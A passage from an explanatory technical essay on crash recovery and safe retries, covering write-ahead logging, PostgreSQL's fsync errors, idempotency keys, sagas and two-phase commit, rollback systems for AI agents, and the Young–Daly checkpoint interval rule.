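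To be able to undo the deletion of a file, ARIES would first have to copy the whole file into the log, so it instead postpones the deletion until the transaction is certain to commit and logs it as a pending action. If the machine crashes after the commit but before the deletion, recovery deletes the file. An agent harness can similarly record an action as pending before taking it.

In the terms used earlier, a database that relies on this kind of recovery is safe to resume but not safe to abandon. In the example, the pages on disk are wrong until recovery runs, and anyone who read them directly would see A still owing $100. Recovery also normally undoes unfinished transactions instead of continuing them, so the program that recorded B's payment has to start again. Mohan and colleagues describe undoing such a transaction only as far as a savepoint, a marked place within it, and continuing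 from there, but this requires the system to have saved the program's own state too.

### Repair tools that cannot survive a crash

Any recovery program may be killed while running, since whatever caused the first crash may happen again. At the High Performance Computing Center in Texas, a power failure triggered an automatic repair of several file systems, and a second power failure interrupted it. The center lost a lot of data, though it is unclear which step of the repair was responsible.

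This incident prompted Gatla, Hameed and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust File System Checkers*, to test such repair tools. They ran e2fsck, the standard repair tool for the Linux file system ext4, on 175 damaged file systems. They simulated an interruption after every 512 bytes the tool wrote, ran the tool again to completion, and compared the result with an uninterrupted repair. For 34 file systems, at least one interruption caused damage that the second run could not fix, and some file systems became completely unusable.

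The tool had an optional undo log intended to prevent this. When Gatla and colleagues turned it on, the number of damaged file systems stayed at 34. The tool created each log record before making the corresponding repair, but it passed both to the operating system without controlling which reached the disk first. A repair could therefore reach the disk before the record needed to reverse it, which violates the write-ahead rule.

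Gatla and colleagues fixed this by making the tool wait for each log record to reach the disk, which was slow. They then built a version that writes a group of planned repairs to a redo log, waits once for the log to reach the disk, and only then changes the file system. This version survived every interruption they tested. It was up to nine times as fast as their first fix and at most 12% slower than the original, unprotected tool.

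### When saved data is not really saved

Write-ahead logging assumes that data is on disk when the operating system reports that it is. An ordinary write only hands data to the operating system, which writes it to disk later, so a power failure before then can erase it. A program that needs to be sure the data is on disk calls fsync, which is supposed to return only once it is.

In March 2018, Ringer, in *PostgreSQL's handling of fsync() errors is unsafe and risks data loss*, reported that PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, had misunderstood fsync. A PostgreSQL checkpoint writes changed pages to the data files and calls fsync on each file. If every call succeeds, recovery no longer needs the older part of the log. Ringer had investigated a case in which a user's data became corrupted after a storage error:

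1. PostgreSQL handed changed pages to Linux, and Linux failed to write some of them to disk.
2. PostgreSQL called fsync, which returned an error. PostgreSQL correctly treated the checkpoint as failed.
3. PostgreSQL tried the checkpoint again and repeated the fsync call, but did not hand over the pages again.
4. Linux had already marked the failed pages as saved and cleared the error, so the second call succeeded without writing them.
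5. PostgreSQL completed the checkpoint and moved its starting point for recovery past the log records that contained the lost changes.

Ringer rescued the data by making PostgreSQL start recovery from before the false checkpoint, so that it redid the missing changes.

The developers disagreed about who was at fault. Tom Lane, a longtime PostgreSQL developer, argued that under the POSIX standard, a successful fsync means all earlier writes have reached the disk. Ringer found nothing in the standard about what should happen after an error. Linux developer Ted Ts'o explained that the most common cause of such errors is someone unplugging a USB drive too early (Corbet, 2018, *PostgreSQL's fsync() surprise*). If Linux kept every page it could no longer write to the drive, it might run out of memory. The FreeBSD operating system does keep failed pages to try writing them again, unless the device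 is gone, according to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors*.

Ringer proposed that PostgreSQL should crash when fsync fails. Lane first replied "Surely you jest", but the developers adopted the idea in November 2018. *PANIC on fsync() failure* (Munro, 2018) explains that the only remaining copy of the data may be in the log. Crashing forces PostgreSQL to write the pages again from the log. This is the crash-only approach of turning an uncertain fault into a crash that the program can handle. PostgreSQL's manual for version 18 still lists crashing as the default. MySQL and MongoDB's storage engine made similar changes.

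A program can crash in response to an error only if it receives the error. PostgreSQL leaves most fsync calls to a separate process, which might not open a file until after a write to it has failed. On some versions of Linux, that process never received the earlier error. Linux 4.16 and later normally report it, but according to the PostgreSQL wiki, Linux can still discard the error if no program has the file open and the system needs memory.

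*Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* (Rebello, Patel and colleagues, 2020) then tested how other software handles the problem by making individual disk writes fail on three Linux file systems, ext4, XFS and Btrfs. All three marked the failed pages as saved. With ext4 and XFS, a program could still read the new data from memory even though the disk had the old data. Btrfs restored the old data in memory.

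The researchers then simulated these responses while five data stores, Redis, LMDB, LevelDB, SQLite and PostgreSQL, each added or updated one entry. None handled every failure correctly. Redis ignored fsync's result and always reported success. PostgreSQL's deliberate crash did not always help, because the restarted database could read the log from the operating system's memory instead of from the disk. A user could get an error that a transaction had failed and then find its changes in the database. If the billing agent trusted that error and recorded B's payment again, the database could list it twice.

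PostgreSQL could also lose data with an ext4 setting that some developers choose for extra safety. With this setting, ext4 first writes data to its own log, so fsync can succeed before a later write to the data's permanent location fails. If PostgreSQL has already discarded its own log records by then, it can't recover the data. Reading and writing PostgreSQL's log directly on the disk prevented the false reports of failure, but not this loss.

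These tests show that failures are possible but don't measure how often they happen. *Postgres and fsync* (Freund, 2018) notes that the problem requires a storage failure that no backup disk can cover. On the file system OpenZFS, fsync waits until the data is safe, possibly forever, instead of reporting an error. This doesn't fully solve the problem. *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can’t fail (and what happens when it does)* (2024) describes rare cases in which a repaired system reports success even though the data never reached the disk.

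### Stores that do not overwrite their data

ARIES needs undo because it writes new pages over old ones. A copy-on-write store keeps the old pages until the new ones are complete. LMDB, a small database that runs inside other programs, arranges its pages in a tree. To change an entry, it writes new copies of the pages from that entry up to the root into unused space. It calls fsync and then updates one of two special pages to point to the new root. Readers use whichever of the two has the higher transaction number.

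If LMDB crashes before it updates the special page, readers still find the complete old tree, and if it crashes afterward, they find the complete new one. There is nothing to undo or redo, so unlike a database that uses ARIES, LMDB leaves data on disk that is usable without a recovery step. In exchange, it has to copy several pages for even a small change.

LevelDB, which is log-structured, adds each change to a log and then to a table in memory. When the table is full, LevelDB writes it to a new file, which it never modifies. After a crash, it turns what remains in the log into another such file, using checksums to reject damaged records.

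Both designs still need fsync. LMDB must have its new pages on disk before it points to them, and LevelDB must have its log on disk before it reports success. In Rebello and colleagues' tests, both sometimes reported that a change had failed and then returned the new value after a restart.

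## When is it safe to do the same thing twice?

ARIES can safely repeat "add $80" because the page that stores the total also stores a stamp showing whether the total includes the change. The billing agent has no such stamp for its charges, because the payment company moves the money. It can safely retry a charge only if that company can recognize the second request as a repeat.

### What idempotence means

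In mathematics, a function f is idempotent if applying it to its own result changes nothing further:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

*Idempotence in math and computing* (Jessitron, 2013) illustrates idempotence with absolute value. The absolute value of −5 is 5, and taking the absolute value again still gives 5. In computing, the value can be the state of a system and the function an operation that changes it. Setting a balance to 50 is idempotent because the balance is 50 whether the operation runs once or twice, but adding 50 is not, because running it twice adds 100. Deleting a file is idempotent even if the second attempt returns a "not found" error, since only the effect has to be the same, not the reply.

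The formula leaves out anything that happens between the two runs. As engmark warns in *Faux idempotence*, an attempt to run X twice almost always turns into X, Y, X, where Y is outside the programmer's control. Suppose a program sends "set the balance to 50", gets no answer and sends it again, but the network delays the second copy. Meanwhile, another program sets the balance to 70. The late copy then arrives and resets the balance to 50.

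Engineers therefore need a stronger property. If h is whatever happens between the two attempts, the second attempt should change nothing that h left behind:

f(h(f(x))) = h(f(x))

In the example, the left side is 50 and the right side is 70, so "set the balance to 50" fails. The operation "add 50 for payment 17, unless payment 17 is already on the list of applied payments" passes. The first run adds 50 and puts payment 17 on the list, so a later repeat does nothing, whatever the balance is by then. This works as long as h does not remove payment 17 from the list.

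*Idempotent Messages* (2007), a comment on a paper by the engineer Pat Helland, points out that a series of idempotent operations may not be idempotent as a whole. Suppose a program copies a customer's balance of $80 onto an invoice and then sets the balance to zero. Either step alone is safe to repeat. But if the program restarts from the beginning after both steps, it copies the new balance and the invoice shows $0.

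Repeats can also change the order of events. The newsletter dtornow225 describes a program that takes a message from a queue and crashes before acknowledging it. The queue delivers the message again only after a timeout, so later messages may be processed first. If the delayed message is a deposit and the next one is a withdrawal, the account can be overdrawn even though each is applied only once.

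### The lost request and the lost reply

An agent that gets no reply after asking to charge B can't tell whether the network lost its request or the payment company's reply, so it has to do the same thing in both cases. It may charge B twice if it retries, or never if it gives up. Extra confirmations don't solve this, because the network can lose the last confirmation too.

The usual way out is to retry and have the receiver discard duplicates. Brooker (2014) knows of no good solution that covers every kind of side effect, and suspects that none exists, but says idempotence works very well in practice. For operations that are not naturally idempotent, the sender (the client) attaches an idempotency key. Brandur Leach, writing for the payment company Stripe in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, lists three points at which a call can fail and what the receiver then does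 with a repeat:

| Where the first call failed | What the receiver does with the repeat |
|---|---|
| While connecting | Processes it as a new request |
| Partway through the work | Continues the work, or starts again if its database undid the first attempt |
| After the work, before the reply arrived | Returns the saved result |

The client doesn't need to know which of these happened. It sends the same request with the same key every time.

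### How an idempotency key works

1. The client creates a key for the operation, usually a long random string, and saves it in durable state together with the details of the request.
2. The client sends the request and the key.
3. In one database transaction, the receiver adds the key to a table that accepts each key only once, makes the change and saves its response.
4. The client records the response. If none arrives, it returns to step 2 with the same key and the same details.

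The client has to save the key before sending the request. If the billing agent holds the key only in memory and an operator kills it after it sends the request, the restarted agent has to make a new key, and the payment company treats the retry as a new charge.

A client can also derive the key from something it has already saved. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* suggests the ID of a shopping cart. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a riskier method, computing the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its content and a time interval. A retry that falls into the next interval gets a different key, so the receiver can't recognize it as a retry. And if the agent means to make two identical payments within one interval, both get the same key, so the second never happens.

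*Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) stresses that the receiver has to save the key and the effect in the same transaction. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps either loses the charge or repeats it, as with the agent's own records. The single transaction also handles two copies of a request that arrive at once. In the design described in *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), the second copy waits for the first one's transaction. If that transaction commits, the second copy gets the saved receipt. If it aborts, the effect record is removed too, and the second copy can then do the work.

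*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a draft payment protocol in which the server adds to a customer's spending total before it replies. In a formal model of the draft, the server counted the same spending twice when its reply was lost and the request was retried. Saving the key, the cost and the result together fixed the problem in the model. The published code did not yet include the spending total, so the finding is about the draft's design.

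One transaction is not enough when the receiver itself has to call an outside service. In *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres*, Leach uses the example of an app that books rides and charges for them through Stripe. He splits the work at each outside call. Each stretch of local work runs as one transaction, which also saves a "recovery point", the name of the last stage completed. A retry continues from there.

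If the app's server dies while waiting for Stripe, the retry sends the charge request with the same key as the first attempt, so Stripe charges the customer only once. This works only if every service in the chain accepts a key. If a service doesn't accept one and its response never arrives, Leach advises marking the operation as failed rather than risking a repeat.

He also suggests a "completer", a program on the receiver's side that finishes requests whose clients have disconnected. This helps when a customer's phone loses its connection. But if an operator kills an agent to prevent a charge, a completer may carry out the charge anyway.

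The billing agent can avoid charging B twice by saving "charge B $80" and a key in the company's database before it sends the request. If the agent is killed and restarted, it finds this entry without a result and sends the request again with the same key. If the first charge went through, the payment company returns the saved response. If the first request is still on its way, only the copy that arrives first makes the charge.

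### Stripe's rules and the draft standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a common format for keys. In *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) define a field that a client can add to any web request. The table compares their draft with the older and more widely used version of Stripe's interface, API v1, as Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes it:

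| Situation when a key arrives again | Stripe API v1 | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| The first request has finished | Returns the saved response, even if it was an error | The server should answer in line with the request having been completed as the user intended |
| The first request is still running | Returns a conflict error | The server should return a conflict error |
| The details of the request have changed | Returns an error | The server should return an error |
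| The key has expired | Processes it as a new request | The server sets and publishes its own expiry policy |

Since September 2015, Stripe has checked that a request reusing a key has the same details as the original. Without this check, if a bug gave two customers' charges the same key, Stripe could skip the second charge and send the client the first one's success message. If Stripe rejects a request before starting work on it, because of an invalid detail, for example, it saves nothing, and the client can correct the request and try again.

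Stripe tells clients to treat a general server error (code 500) as an unknown outcome, because the charge may have gone through. API v1 saves that error and returns it every time the client repeats the request with the same key. Retrying with a new key could charge the customer twice, so the client first has to check whether the original charge went through. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, the newer API v2 instead retries the failed work and returns an updated response.

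The IETF draft is still not a standard. Jena and Dalal published the first version in November 2020, and the October 2025 version expired in April 2026. The current version dates from October 22, 2026, and its wording on what to return for a completed request is under discussion. Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay already use a field with the proposed name, while PayPal uses its own field and Square puts the key in the body of the request. According to the draft, a client can't assume an unfamiliar server will act on the key. A server that ignores it may process every retry as a new request.

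### When the receiver forgets the key

Receivers keep keys for a limited time. Stripe's API v1 keeps them for at least 24 hours and API v2 for 30 days, while the billing service Chargebee keeps them for 30 minutes. After a receiver deletes a key, it treats the next request with that key as new.

Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, works out how long a key has to last for a program that reads a stream of orders and charges for each one. After a crash, the program returns to its last checkpoint and reprocesses the orders since then. The longest delay between two attempts at the same charge is roughly the time between checkpoints, plus the outage, the restart, the time to clear the backlog and any lateness in the incoming data. In Sharma's example, with checkpoints every minute, a 45-minute outage, a 30-second restart and a backlog that takes as long to clear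 as the interruption lasted, this comes to about 92 minutes. A key that lasts 24 hours is long enough, but one that expires after 30 minutes is not.

Sharma tested this by killing a program with SIGKILL while it charged customers through a simulated payment service. In all six scenarios where the key expired before the retry, the service charged twice. When Sharma repeated those scenarios with keys that never expired, the service charged once. If the program sent no key, or made a new one for each attempt, the service charged twice no matter how long it kept keys.

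An ordered stop can easily last longer than an outage, and a long stop can make an agent less safe to resume. If an operator kills the billing agent on Friday and spends the weekend investigating, Stripe may have deleted the idempotency keys for API v1 requests by Monday. Stripe advises against retrying a charge whose outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one. Someone has to check Stripe's records, and contact its support staff if the records don't show whether the charge went through.

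### Natural identifiers, conditional writes and status queries

Some operations don't need an idempotency key because they name the thing they act on. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* describes a request to terminate a particular machine as idempotent by default. A request to launch a machine needs a client token (AWS's name for an idempotency key), because repeating the request without one could launch a second machine.

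A client can give a new record a natural identifier too, by choosing its ID in advance. Repeating "create invoice 1042" then can't create a second invoice. In *Simple internal idempotency by ID*, Leach describes how his team used records' own IDs for retries between two internal services because it did not want to build a whole system for keys. The protection lasts only as long as the record, so if someone deletes invoice 1042, a late repeat may create it again.

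A conditional write takes effect only if the data has not changed since the client read it. On the web, a server can label each version of a record with a tag, which the client sends back in a field called If-Match. "Set the balance to 50 if the version is still 7" can take effect only once, because the write creates version 8. The condition also stops the delayed request from overwriting 70, a problem the HTTP standard calls a ["lost update"].

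When the condition fails, http.dev advises the client to fetch the current version, reapply its change and submit the result with the new tag. This is right if another program changed the record, but it can apply the change twice if the client's own write succeeded and the reply was lost. Suppose a client reads a balance of 100 and tries to add 50 by writing 150. The write succeeds, but the reply is lost. The retry fails because the version has changed, so the client fetches 150, adds 50 and writes 200. To avoid this, the client needs a way to recognize its own earlier write, such as a payment number in the record.

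Before retrying, a client can send a status query to find out whether the operation has already happened. This works best when the client has attached its own identifier to the operation. Stripe, for example, lets clients store one with a charge and match it to their records later. But the answer may be out of date. By default, lists in Stripe's API v2 can lag behind recent changes. The answer also won't include a request that is still on its way. Li proves that if there is no limit on how long a request can take, checking before retrying can't guarantee exactly one charge. Status queries are still useful when a service doesn't accept idempotency keys or has deleted them.

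### Why the application has to recognize repeats

Network software already removes some duplicates. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, delivers each byte once and in order, but only within one connection between two running processes. When an operator kills the agent, that connection ends. The restarted agent opens a new one, and TCP has no record that the second request to charge B repeats the first.

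An acknowledgment from the network or a message queue shows only that the next machine has the message, not that anyone has charged B. The payment company may pass the work on to a bank. It may also run many servers and route the retry to one that never handled the first attempt, so the servers need a shared record of keys.

Two requests to charge B $80 may be one sale sent twice or two separate sales. Even a network that never lost or repeated a message would not remove this ambiguity. The sending application has to mark the difference with a key, and the application that makes the charge has to save that key with the charge.

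## What happens to a job half finished across several systems?

Suppose an agent has to pay for a flight, book a hotel, reserve a rental car and email the itinerary to the traveler. An operator kills it after it pays for the flight but before it books the hotel. The payment had an idempotency key, the airline's database is intact, and the agent's records are correct. However, the task is not safe to abandon, because the traveler has a flight and no hotel.

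A single database would undo the unfinished transaction, but the airline and the hotel have separate databases, and neither log contains the other's changes. Some other program has to make the bookings succeed or fail together, and an operator can kill that program too.

### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit extends the all-or-nothing transaction to several databases. A program called the coordinator first asks each participant to prepare. The airline's database saves what it needs to confirm or release the seat, locks the seat and votes yes. After that, it can't back out on its own. If every participant votes yes, the coordinator writes "commit" to its log and tells them all to go ahead. Otherwise, it tells them to abort. Writing "commit" to the log is the commit point, after which nobody can withdraw the action.

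If the coordinator dies after the votes but before telling the airline the decision, the airline has to keep the seat locked. It can't release the seat, because the hotel may already have received an order to commit, and it can't confirm the sale, because the decision may have been to abort. A lease would be dangerous, since it could expire and release the seat just as the hotel confirmed the room. The participants may have to wait until the coordinator restarts and reads its log. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives this risk of blocking as a reason to use another method for agents.

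Every company involved also has to support the protocol. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that arbitrary web services, mail servers and file operations do not. Some services offer try-confirm-cancel instead, in which the caller makes tentative reservations and later confirms or cancels each one. If unconfirmed reservations expire by themselves, an agent killed before its first confirmation leaves nothing to clean up, but one killed between two confirmations still leaves the trip half booked.

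### Sagas and compensation

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for jobs too long to run as one transaction. A saga splits the job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits immediately in its own system. Each step has a compensation, a later action that makes up for it, such as canceling a booking. If step Tⱼ fails, the program runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

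Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

If the car reservation fails, for example, the agent cancels the hotel and then the flight. No company has to hold a lock while it waits for the others, but without locks, outsiders can see the unfinished job. Another customer may find the flight full and book elsewhere minutes before the agent cancels the seat.

Code that cancels the flight when a later step reports an error can't run after a hard kill, because the kill ends the process it runs in. To survive a kill, the saga has to save its progress durably, along with the data its compensations need. For a trip, Chang and Geng include booking references, prices and cancellation deadlines in that data. A restarted process can then cancel the flight, but it may be too late for a free cancellation.

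The process may also die while running compensations, so they have to be safe to repeat. ExoFlow, a system for running multi-step jobs, requires each externally visible task to be idempotent or have an idempotent rollback, according to *Agent libOS* (2026).

A kill can leave the outcome of the saga's latest step unknown. If the agent was killed while waiting for the hotel's reply, the restarted agent has no record of whether there is a booking to cancel. If the hotel accepts idempotency keys, the agent can repeat the request with the same key, get a booking reference and use it to cancel the booking.

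### Staging and the transactional outbox

With staging, a program prepares its changes in a private area, and none take effect until a single commit. A travel agent (human or AI) can draft the whole itinerary before paying for anything. If the program is killed before the commit, it leaves only a draft, which anyone can delete. But some steps need a real answer from outside. An agent can't email the hotel's confirmation number before the hotel issues it.

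A commit is indivisible only if it happens in one place. A database can switch to a new version of its data in one step, but an agent committing four staged bookings has to contact four companies in turn, and it can die after contacting the second.

The transactional outbox solves a smaller version of this problem, in which a program must update its own database and send a message. A kill between the two steps would leave one done without the other. To prevent this, the program saves the itinerary and the unsent email in the same database transaction, so a kill leaves either both or neither. A separate program, the relay, then reads the outbox, sends the email and marks it as sent. This gives at-least-once delivery, so the receiver still needs a way to recognize repeats. The relay also keeps sending after an operator kills the agent, unless the operator stops the relay too.

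### Finish the job or undo it?

After a kill, a restarted process can run forward by completing the remaining steps, or roll back by compensating for the finished ones. Running forward fails if a remaining step can no longer succeed, for example because the hotel has sold its last room, and rolling back fails if a finished step has no adequate compensation. It therefore helps to put the steps that are easy to cancel first and the hard ones last. Once an agent has bought a nonrefundable ticket, booking the rest of the trip is usually cheaper than undoing it.

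Both directions require something to run again. The table shows what happens if nothing does:

| Method | Moment of the kill | If nothing runs again | What a restart has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | After the votes, before the decision goes out | The seat and room stay locked | Announce the logged decision, or abort if there is none |
| Saga | After the flight, before the hotel | The traveler has a flight but no hotel | Book the rest or cancel the flight |
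| Staging | Before the commit | Only a draft exists | Nothing |
| Staging | While releasing several actions | Some have taken effect | Release the rest or compensate |
| Outbox | After the transaction, before sending | The data is saved, but the email is unsent | Send the email |

Only the staged draft can always be left alone. The right way to recover also depends on why the agent was killed. If a power failure killed it, the traveler probably wants the remaining bookings finished. If an operator killed it because it had the wrong dates, continuing would add a hotel booking for the wrong dates to the flight already booked for them. Rolling back is then better, but someone has to do it without restarting the agent, for example with a small program that can only cancel bookings.

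### Undo for AI agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for giving agents an undo function. It argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to review the action beforehand, so an agent could act first if the user could undo the action later. Its system could copy an email before deleting it. For actions that can't be undone, the paper proposed limiting the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

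SagaLLM, by Chang and Geng, applies sagas to groups of agents. In its travel example, each flight, hotel and train booking has a matching cancellation. The system records what has happened in storage outside the language model, because models lose track of earlier events in long conversations. In one test, a traffic alert at 1:00 disrupted a plan for getting friends to a wedding. The model DeepSeek R1 responded by sending a driver toward the airport, although under its original plan he had arrived there at 12:40.

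Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems, but didn't kill any processes or use real bookings. The results support keeping a durable history, but they don't show that cancellations work after a crash. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a prompted model to find the right compensation and its inputs. If the model invents a booking reference, it could make the damage worse.

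### Holding back what cannot be undone

Atomix runs reversible actions, such as a refundable reservation, immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It delays actions that are easy to buffer, such as writing a local file, and holds irreversible ones, such as emails and money transfers, until the commit. In the trip example, the agent gets real confirmations for the flight, hotel and car, but only a notice that its email is queued. Atomix commits once the agent has finished its calls and no earlier, conflicting work on the same bookings can still arrive.

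Mohammadi and colleagues compared this with simplified versions of other methods, using a workflow that tried to send emails which should never have gone out because, for example, a tool had failed or the agent had relied on outdated data. Each method faced 500 such attempts:

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labeled as reversible or bufferable | 300 |
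| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating calls | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails. The saga did badly because it sends first and compensates later, and an email can't be unsent. Atomix depends on a developer labeling each tool correctly, as the third row shows.

Atomix's advantage was less clear in a test of ordinary recovery. The researchers gave an agent 30 customer-service tasks and made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%. The agent completed 17 tasks without leftover or duplicate effects using Atomix, 16 by restoring checkpoints (a statistical tie), and at most two with any other method. These faults were only reported errors, so a running process was always available to compensate. Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim full protection against crashes. Their prototype runs in a single process, and they checked its crash-safe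 removal of duplicates only with unit tests. If Atomix has to release two irreversible actions and the second keeps failing, it can only record the partial result for an operator.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, combine staging with an outbox. Cordon puts an agent's file changes in a private copy and its outside actions in an outbox, checks the whole task, and then commits. Just before committing, it saves a list of the staged changes and pending actions. What it does after a crash depends on how far the task had got:

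| State at the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record of any command running | Aborts |
| Partway through running commands | Asks a person to review it |
| Checking the task | Checks it again |
| About to commit | Finishes if the saved list still matches the files, otherwise rolls back |
| Outside action already sent | Does not resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

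Cordon requires manual review because it cannot prove how much of a command ran before the crash. This is a cautious way to handle unknown outcomes, but a task killed while a command is running may have to wait for a person.

Chen and colleagues tested rollback in 15 trials in which an agent took a bad step. Cordon restored the files every time, in a median of about four milliseconds, and the task could continue. Restoring files with Git, a version-control program, failed in all 15 trials because Git leaves untracked files in place by default. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 trials but did not restore changed file permissions. The trials did not test what happens if Cordon is killed during a commit.

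In a separate test of 45 risky workflows, such as ones that leaked a password or deleted many files, Cordon stopped the harmful action in all of them before it took effect. Substitutes modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. The researchers built the workflows around risks that emerge only across several steps, the kind Cordon is designed to detect, so the result may not carry over to other risks.

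### Effects outside the private copy

Staging protects only the changes that go through it. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) examines 147 failures on one commercial platform where agents write and repair software. The agents worked in a copy-on-write workspace, which keeps changes in a private copy until the platform accepts them. This kept a crashed agent's file changes from taking effect twice.

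The platform's developers kept one service's event log outside the workspace so that a cleanup check would not erase it. Over four hours, six runs of the same job's checks left 21 events there. A test that expected exactly one event found three, including some from earlier runs, so the agent could not pass however good its code was. Shaikh and colleagues found four other kinds of effect outside the workspace: installing packages, writing to services' databases, running scripts triggered by file changes, and calling model providers, which costs money each time the platform retries. The study covers one system, diagnosed by the team that built it, so it shows how effects can escape the workspace but not how often they do elsewhere.

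### Undoing one step after others have used it

Rolling back a single step can break later steps that relied on it. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a meeting time and then sends invitations. If the calendar data is out of date, the agent can return to its checkpoint and find a new time, but this leaves the job inconsistent because the guests still have invitations for the old one.

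DART looks for the latest checkpoint within the failed step that it can restore without undoing anything later work has used or reversing an action its rules mark as irreversible. In tests on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks where later work was already final, returning to the start of the failed step never worked. DART succeeded every time and typically repeated one or two actions, while rerunning the whole task repeated about 17 to 29. In an audit of 47 recoveries, DART allowed 35 rollbacks, all of them safe, and correctly blocked the other 12.

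If DART finds no suitable checkpoint, it reruns the whole task. Yang and colleagues call this safe, but it is safe only if the tools can detect repeated actions. Otherwise, the rerun sends the guests a second set of invitations. DART also needs people to define the steps and their dependencies in advance, and it reacts only to failures that the software reports.

### Where compensation fails

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the exact earlier state. Someone must have saved that state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An email or a leaked password fails the last condition as soon as someone reads it. Replacing the password prevents further use but can't take back whatever an intruder has already copied. A refund returns the money but doesn't remove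 the charge from the customer's record or reverse an overdraft fee that the charge caused.

Restoring the old state can also do new harm. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had someone else edit another paragraph, and then restored the agent's saved copy, which erased the other person's work. Merging the two versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. Deleting a database table that an agent had created also deleted a row someone had added since. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others. It proposes sorting actions before an agent runs by whether they can be compensated, and requiring explicit authorization for those that can't.

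Such actions may be common. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use, putting 333 in the safest class, which includes read-only tools, and 115 of the remaining 203 in the least reversible. These are draft ratings. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, he agreed with only 75. Where he disagreed, it was mostly because he thought the tools were harder to reverse. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works related to agents with lasting memory or other state and found that the works concentrate more on storing and retrieving this state than on recovering it. They call rollback the rarest capability.

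An agent may repeat its mistake even after a perfect rollback. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the AI model Claude to analyze 95 failed runs. By Claude's assessment, restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

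## How often should a long computation save its state?

A long computation that only reads data and produces numbers, such as training an AI model, has no outside effects to undo, so killing it mostly loses time. To limit that loss, the program saves a checkpoint at intervals. After a kill, a new process loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but slows the computation, so the best interval depends on how long a save takes and how often interruptions occur.

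### Machines that the provider can take back

Preemptible machines, such as Spot Instances, cost less because the provider can take them back. AWS's *Using Spot Instances* puts the discount at up to 90%. At a 90% discount, a job that loses a tenth of its time to interruptions still costs about 11% of the regular price per hour of useful work.

A program can use the provider's warning to save one last checkpoint, so that it has almost nothing to repeat. Google Cloud gives a preemptible machine up to 30 seconds to shut down before forcing the power off, but doesn't guarantee that time. Google Cloud's *Create and use Spot VMs* describes an optional notice of 120 seconds. AWS usually gives Spot Instances two minutes' notice, but if the customer has chosen hibernation, which saves the machine's memory to disk, AWS starts hibernating the machine immediately.

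A program can complete an 18-second save within Google's 30-second warning, but not a save that takes several minutes. A machine can also fail without warning, so the program has to save regularly as well.

### The Young–Daly rule

John Young published a formula for the best interval in 1974, and John Daly later refined it. It uses three quantities:

- C is the time for which a save holds up the computation.
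- M is the mean time between failures.
- T is the interval between saves.

Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Between one failure and the next, the program saves about M/T times, and each save costs C. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval, so the program has to repeat T/2 of work. It also needs some time R to restart. The time lost per failure is therefore:

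CM/T + T/2 + R

Dividing by M gives the share of time lost:

C/T + T/2M + R/M

The last term doesn't depend on T, so it has no effect on the choice of interval. The other two pull in opposite directions, and their sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−C/T² + 1/2M = 0

T = √(2CM)

At this interval, saving and repeated work take equal amounts of time, and together they take up a fraction √(2C/M) of the running time. Making saves four times as fast therefore halves this fraction.

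The interval doesn't have to be exact. Doubling or halving the best interval raises this loss by only 25%, and tripling it raises the loss by 67%. The rule also doesn't require failures to follow a particular pattern, since *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) finds that the average loss is half an interval for any distribution of failures. But the rule is an approximation that works only when saving and restarting take little time compared with M, according to *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013).

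### Llama 3 as an example

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training the company's largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Meta had planned 47 of the interruptions, and most of the 419 unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Because the GPUs work in step, one failed GPU can force the whole job to restart.

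Fifty-four days is 1,296 hours, so an unexpected interruption came every 3.1 hours on average. The rule then gives:

| Time per save | Best interval | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 3% |

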